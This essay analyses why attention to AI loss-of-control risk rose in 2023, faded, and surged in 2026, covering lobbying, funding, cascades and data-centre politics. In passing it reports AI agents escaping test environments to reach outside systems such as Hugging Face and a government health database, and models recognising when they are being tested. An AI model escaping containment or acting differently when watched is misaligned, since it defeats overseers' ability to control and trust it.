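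In September, Sacks himself preferred product liability to official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability costs a small company nothing until its product hurts someone, and it lets courts judge real harm rather than forecasts. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion in damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses, and the developer would have too little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.

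Anthropic voluntarily adopted some of Amodei's proposals in a weaker form. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, a small fraction of the period he recommended for everyone. If a developer finished a new model every 180 days, a 14-day wait would leave it without the new model's help for 8% of that time, and a 75-day wait for 42%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) linked the difference to pressure from investors. A company that waits alone also falls behind its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law.

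He also announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model for at least six weeks, until January, and had moved staff to security work. Such a delay is expensive for a company that had sold its first public shares that month. The shares were nevertheless up about 8% early that day, though one morning's trading can't show why. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that in early November, before the announcement, an outside evaluator had found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

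### Campaign money and access to ministers

AI companies and their investors also funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees founded in August 2025, had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The network wants one national AI policy and opposes candidates who support strict state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Google and Meta funded a third group, which had $10 million for California legislative elections.

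On 30 November, Brockman and Altman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans. They also wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Brockman had earlier funded a campaign against state AI rules that were much less strict. His positions would be consistent if he wants national limits but no state ones, though both the donations and the memo are relevant to judging OpenAI's position.

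The advertisements were often about subjects other than AI. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI. It attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a technology company that works for the immigration authorities. Campaign money can therefore influence AI policy without making voters pay more attention to AI. The money didn't guarantee success, and Transformer judged after the midterms that the pro-safety groups had done better.

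US lobbying disclosures give a rough measure of access. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million, and Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI. Companies must list the bills and topics they lobbied on but don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, so researchers cannot calculate from the disclosures how much money went into warnings about loss of control.

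Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found records of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Some imbalance was to be expected because the companies would have to follow the new rules, but the people the rules were meant to protect had far fewer chances to speak, whichever risk they cared about.

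Talking about extreme risk can help a company gain access to government. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and the government's account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The campaigners who wrote to him that October had no comparable invitation to the summit at Bletchley Park. However, Anthropic's agreement with the British government shows that promises of economic growth are at least as useful.

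### Who pays for the warnings and the criticism

Much of the money for research and advocacy on existential risk comes from a few technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy's money helped pay for AI fellows in congressional offices, and quoted critics who thought this directed lawmakers' attention towards distant risks. The organisation that placed the fellows denied promoting any particular policy.

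Some of these donors have links to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. His wife, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn might gain if Anthropic's reputation for safety increases its value, but the institute has campaigned for a pause that would hurt his investment.

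Groups that work on present harms need donors too. The ten philanthropies that promised more than $200 million in November 2023 gave those groups a reason to emphasise current problems, just as Open Philanthropy's funding gave others a reason to emphasise future ones. Specialists on every side also have career incentives. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published one calling much of the talk about AI a con. All four were more likely to sell books if they were certain than if they were undecided.

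Funders can affect the debate without changing anyone's opinion. A foundation that believes extinction is likely will hire people who already agree, which gives them time to write reports and meet officials. People with other concerns may be equally well informed but have other jobs that leave them less time for this work.

### Whether a motive makes a warning false

Listeners can use a speaker's motive to judge how much a warning adds to the evidence, but not whether the danger exists. Suppose listeners think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a company would issue a warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave their estimate at 10%. Suppose an employee would speak out 60% of the time if the danger was real and 10% of the time if it was not. The employee's warning should raise their estimate to 40% (0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1)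 = 0.4).

For this reason, warnings deserve extra attention when the speaker stands to lose something by giving them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Timnit Gebru, who warned about present harms, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the biases and environmental impact of language models. Google said she had resigned.

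These cases do not fit the idea that warnings are only advertising. But people can also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so making a sacrifice to warn others is better evidence that someone is sincere than that the danger is real.

Yoshua Bengio responds to the suspicion that warnings about AI are marketing by saying that the behaviour is documented and that independent researchers have checked it. His response doesn't cover forecasts of extinction, but it is strong for the July attack, because the evidence came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI's product. Bengio is also unlikely to be promoting AI companies, since in October Transformer published his advice that people who prioritise safety should leave them.

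Reassurances about AI need the same scrutiny as warnings. In September Sacks said of the fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Ten months earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that his financial disclosures showed stakes in at least 449 companies with links to AI, many of which would prefer light regulation. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules. A financial stake doesn't make Sacks wrong about fixed costs or Amodei wrong about loss of control.

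## Why did attention to loss of control rise in 2023, fall back and surge in 2026?

AI companies' financial motives can't explain why attention to the dangers of AI rose so much between 2025 and 2026, because the companies had much the same reasons in both years to advertise those dangers or play them down. The agenda of the Paris summit in February 2025 left out loss of control, while in September 2026 the dangers of AI led the evening news on three American networks. Between those dates, AI agents broke into real companies, many Americans turned against data centres, and more people inside AI companies began to speak publicly.

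### Spring 2023

The first wave of warnings lasted about ten weeks. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) lists the letter among several events that spread fear of AI after ChatGPT's release. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading developer stopped training. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

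At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. The newspaper's article, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) partly reproduces, said that AI could soon be a risk to jobs and, "somewhere down the line", to humanity. Hinton thought Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the year before, when competition from Microsoft's new chatbot drew it into a race.

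On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The three company heads had not signed the pause letter. Signing this statement required little of them, since it didn't ask anyone to stop doing anything.

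Voters could also agree with the warning without giving anything up, and 70% of the 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll did. Politicians adopted the language within months. Bareis and colleagues cite a speech to the European Parliament that echoed the warning, and the British government held its Bletchley Park summit that November.

### How interest faded

OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but much of the public saw the firing as an internal company matter, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks in September 2024, and the Paris summit took place in February 2025.

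Attention to loss of control had faded so far by 24 March 2026 that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, released a podcast episode called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its introduction suggests that people had "moved on" and begun using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. Familiarity probably did make the warnings less convincing. The six months that the pause letter had asked for passed without a pause or a disaster. The letter had not predicted a disaster in that time, but readers who remembered only the alarm could easily conclude that it had been false.

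Critics could also point to a lack of evidence. The December 2025 paper *Humanity in the Age of AI* compared the theory of AI catastrophe with the record of the previous three years. It found no sustained self-improvement by AI, no independent strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that developers could not fix.

Worry about AI didn't necessarily fall when people talked less about extinction. Pew found general concern about AI almost unchanged from August 2023 onwards, and by October 2025 a majority in a YouGov survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. So when attention surged in 2026, few people were hearing the warnings for the first time, and many already believed them.

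### From the summer's incidents to the September warnings

In May and July 2026, AI agents got out of companies' test environments and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. The public learned of at least one earlier episode, at OpenAI, only after learning of the July breach.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Their letter asked for less than the 2023 pause letter, but many of them had the authority to slow their own companies' work.

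Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

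Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improved.

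Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already promoting a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Dario Amodei then called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the Security Council on 23 September that they were willing to slow down. President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would encourage faster development.

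New disclosures kept the story in the news. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Five days later, *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN article (Shammas, 2026), described a mother who stopped walking when she read the warnings on her way home from her children's school.

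### Searches and speeches

If search data are a good guide, the alarm of 2023 barely reached the general public, though it got much more attention from the media and policymakers. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT.

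Google Trends charts may exaggerate the contrast, however. They show relative search volumes, not the number of searches (Stewart 2023, *How popular is ChatGPT?*). The highest point on a chart is set to 100, and everything else is scaled to match. Suppose weekly searches for "AI extinction" rise from 2,000 to 10,000, and the same chart includes a term that peaks at a million. The line for "AI extinction" rises from 0.2 to 1, which looks flat even though searches have grown fivefold. People can also read about the danger without searching for that term.

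Some changes in the data have no clear connection with the news. In 2025, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. Such abrupt jumps and drops look more like the result of automated searching, or a change in how Google collected the data, than a shift in public interest.

No known series of searches for "AI extinction" runs through September 2026, so researchers can't use searches to measure how much larger the second wave was. Searches for a related term, "super intelligence", became hard to interpret soon afterwards. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported on 13 October that American searches for the term had tripled after Trump began using it as a new name for AI. The increase reflects the president's choice of words, so it can't be taken as a sign of fear.

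The number of delegations that mentioned AI in their UN General Assembly speeches rose from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026. Shang (2026), in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, a Chinese report on the closing session, adds that more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights. A UN envoy counted three leaders who mentioned AI in 2017 and 135 in 2026.

These figures compare only 2022 and 2026, so they can't separate the two waves of attention. The 2022 debate took place two months before ChatGPT was released, which means the comparison covers the first wave, the fade and the second wave. The totals for 2022 and 2026 would be the same whether 60 delegations had mentioned AI in 2023 and 100 in 2025, or nearly all the growth had come in the last year.

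The speeches also covered much more than loss of control. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the main AI powers, many of which wanted access to the technology and a say in its rules. South Korea's president proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss the basic benefits, and Turkey's president called for a UN convention. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The word that stood out most in the speeches was "peace", according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), so AI dominated the week less completely than the count suggests.

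### Similar warnings with different reach

Lichtenberg compared how many views employees' resignation posts received on X. Leike's May 2024 post drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about 1 million views after 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

*Fortune* disclosed that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article, so the numbers need checking against other sources. The American Bazaar also reported over a million views for Sharma. Axios reported more than 110 million for Coxon on 9 September, and Forlini (2026) reported more than 150 million a day later. Leike's figure has no such confirmation, but it would have to be more than 20 times too low to match Coxon's.

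View counts measure how often a post appeared on screens, not how many people read or believed it, and one person can account for several views. But X counted views of Sharma's and Coxon's posts the same way over roughly two days, and Coxon had about 150 times as many.

Another post from February 2026 complicates the comparison. "Something Big Is Happening", an AI investor's essay about the technology's progress, drew well over 100 million views, according to *AI could kill all humans!* (Stewartson, 2026). That hostile commentary calls the essay "spooky" and says a chatbot wrote it.

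| Warning | Views on X | After the 2026 agent incidents? | Public opinion on data centres | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | Barely an issue | Employee leaving OpenAI |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | No | Turning against them | Employee leaving Anthropic |
| "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026 | Well over 100 million | No | Turning against them | Investor |
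| Open letter, 28 July 2026 | No comparable figure | Yes | Majority opposed | 1,100 employees |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 150 million in two days | Yes | Majority opposed | Employee leaving Anthropic |

### Did new evidence cause the surge?

The timing suggests that new evidence did not cause the surge. Specialists reacted quickly when the public learned about the Hugging Face breach, and the employees' letter appeared the same month. But the wider surge began 42 days after that letter, with a resignation post that seems to have reported no new incident. Axios described the post as setting out "the broad view that the tech could end humanity".

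Evidence could still have raised attention indirectly, by persuading insiders who then warned everyone else. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that many recent incidents at AI companies had made the danger evident. He also said that models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. If insiders needed a few weeks to absorb the evidence and decide to speak, we would expect a delay between the breach and the surge.

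Governments seem to have responded to the evidence more directly. France called the Security Council meeting about loss of control, and the UN's scientific panel examined the July breach in detail as the General Assembly opened. The incidents also weakened the objection that no such thing had ever happened. But they did not involve the lethal misalignment that the critics of December 2025 had looked for, and a government could accept the evidence of escapes and still reject the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction.

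### Was it an availability cascade?

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes two ways a belief can spread through repetition. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk rely on what others appear to believe. In a reputational cascade, people repeat a belief, or keep their doubts to themselves, to gain others' approval. Kuran and Sunstein argued, for example, that alarm in the late 1970s about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump, had gone far beyond the evidence of harm.

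An informational cascade can start with just two people. Suppose everyone starts out thinking a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. The first two people to speak have worrying clues and say so. The third has a reassuring clue, but two worrying clues against one still make the danger twice as likely to be real as not, so the third person agrees with them. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own clue, so their agreement adds no information. If the danger is not real, the first two people will both have worrying clues one time in nine.

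This theory predicts that similar warnings will vary enormously in reach, because chance early on determines which ones spread. The table fits that prediction. Of two posts about AI from the same month of 2026, the one by the head of a safety team got perhaps a hundredth as much attention as the other. The speed of the September surge also fits the theory.

The reputational version, in which the surge changed what people were willing to say more than what they thought, fits the polls better. Kuran argued in an earlier book, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), that people often hide an opinion until enough others express it, and that public talk can then change suddenly. Many Americans already thought in 2025 that AI might destroy humanity, and their overall view of AI hardly changed in September 2026. Senators and researchers may also have held their views for some time before Coxon's post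 made it easier to state them.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Cascade theory is also too flexible to explain why this rise in attention started in September rather than February, because almost any sudden rise looks like a cascade in hindsight.

### Were people already angry about data centres?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Coxon's warning reached people who already disliked the AI industry. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not a political issue. According to pollsters and trackers, American opinion shifted from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought it was not good to build data centres rapidly, 77% worried about higher electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area.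 Axios also noted that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

This could explain the speed of the political response. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had welcomed data centres but moved to restrict them that summer. Once politicians found that voters approved of resisting the industry over electricity, they could more safely criticise it over the risk of human extinction.

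The explanation does not easily explain why the open letter of July set off no comparable surge, since most people already opposed data centres when 1,100 employees signed it. It also does not explain why anger over electricity bills would make people share a warning about superintelligence rather than one about electricity. A good test would be whether Coxon's post spread further in places with a local dispute over a data centre than in similar places without one, as it should have if the anger mattered.

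### Did it take an insider?

Insiders know things the public doesn't, and they lose something by speaking. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

The table shows that an insider's authority does not by itself explain how much attention a warning gets. Leike and Sharma had led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic and were more senior than Coxon, but each reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. The investor's essay did far better than Sharma's post, although the investor was not an insider. More than a thousand insiders backed the July letter.

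A narrower version is more plausible. Senior colleagues who were still at the company publicly supported Coxon, and Hubinger added a number and a date. Axios judged that his endorsement made the warning "vastly more explosive". Coxon's message was also easier to understand than Leike's complaint about his employer's priorities or Sharma's writing about several interconnected crises. But Coxon's post had more than 110 million views a day after it appeared, and without hourly counts nobody can tell how many came before Hubinger's endorsement.

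### What the timing can and cannot separate

The timing suggests that not just any insider's warning would have had this effect, and that something changed between February and September 2026. At least two things did: agents escaped and opposition to data centres hardened. Every warning in the table came either before either change was complete or after both were, so their effects can't be separated. If a resignation like Coxon's had happened in April, it would have made a useful comparison, because most Americans had turned against data centres by then but no agent had yet reached Hugging Face.

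A cascade could have operated alongside these other causes. The incidents and the anger may have made people more receptive, while repetition determined how far one particular post spread. New evidence better explains what governments chose to discuss, because they held meetings about the incidents themselves. The evidence suggests that a combination of causes produced the public surge, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

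### Will the second wave last?

Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle roughly fits 2023 to 2025. Specialists had discussed loss of control for years before the alarm of spring 2023. Governments responded confidently, holding a summit and founding institutes within eight months. In 2024 they began to face the drawbacks of acting, as companies fought California's bill and European leaders worried about falling behind. By 2025 growth had become the main concern, though the institutes and a yearly scientific report remained.

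Downs's model fits the public less well. He expected people to become alarmed and then discouraged or bored, but few people searched for "AI extinction", and public concern did not fall when news coverage did. His model also allows only for occasional revivals of interest after the peak, but the 2026 revival reached the Security Council and seems to have been larger than the original wave.

Some signs since September point to another decline. Cawley reported in October that American search interest in "AI" was falling, though some people may have switched to the president's term for it. Loss of control was not among the main AI issues in the November elections. Forlini complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people were supposed to do. According to Downs, an audience that sees no affordable remedy is likely to lose interest.

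The argument was still going in late November, however. Eleven weeks after Coxon's resignation, Pinker (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay distinguishing AI safety from "AI doom". A critic would be unlikely to write at such length against an idea that people had forgotten. Coverage in 2026 also drew on material from 2023. When AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026) explained the new fears in September, it cited the 2023 extinction statement.

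Agents are now widely used, so further incidents are likely, and each could bring loss of control back into the news. In 2023, reporters had mostly open letters and forecasts to cover, and those became less interesting with repetition. Incidents can lose their novelty too. If agents break into companies every month, newspapers may come to treat the break-ins as routine, as they do data leaks, and readers may take more notice only when someone is badly hurt.

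More institutions also work on loss of control now than in 2023. Safety institutes and a UN panel can investigate an incident and publish their findings after reporters have turned to other stories. Since September, Britain has set up a cabinet committee on AI, and governments and companies have signed the Paris Call. These are early signs, and such plans can easily lapse, as the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul did.

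Several events in 2027 will put loss of control in front of officials whether or not the public is still interested. The new US Congress can begin hearings in January. António Guterres has asked governments to agree on a framework by November, when Britain hosts the G20 leaders. If loss of control is still a main subject at those meetings after some months without a serious incident, attention to it will have lasted, unlike after Bletchley.
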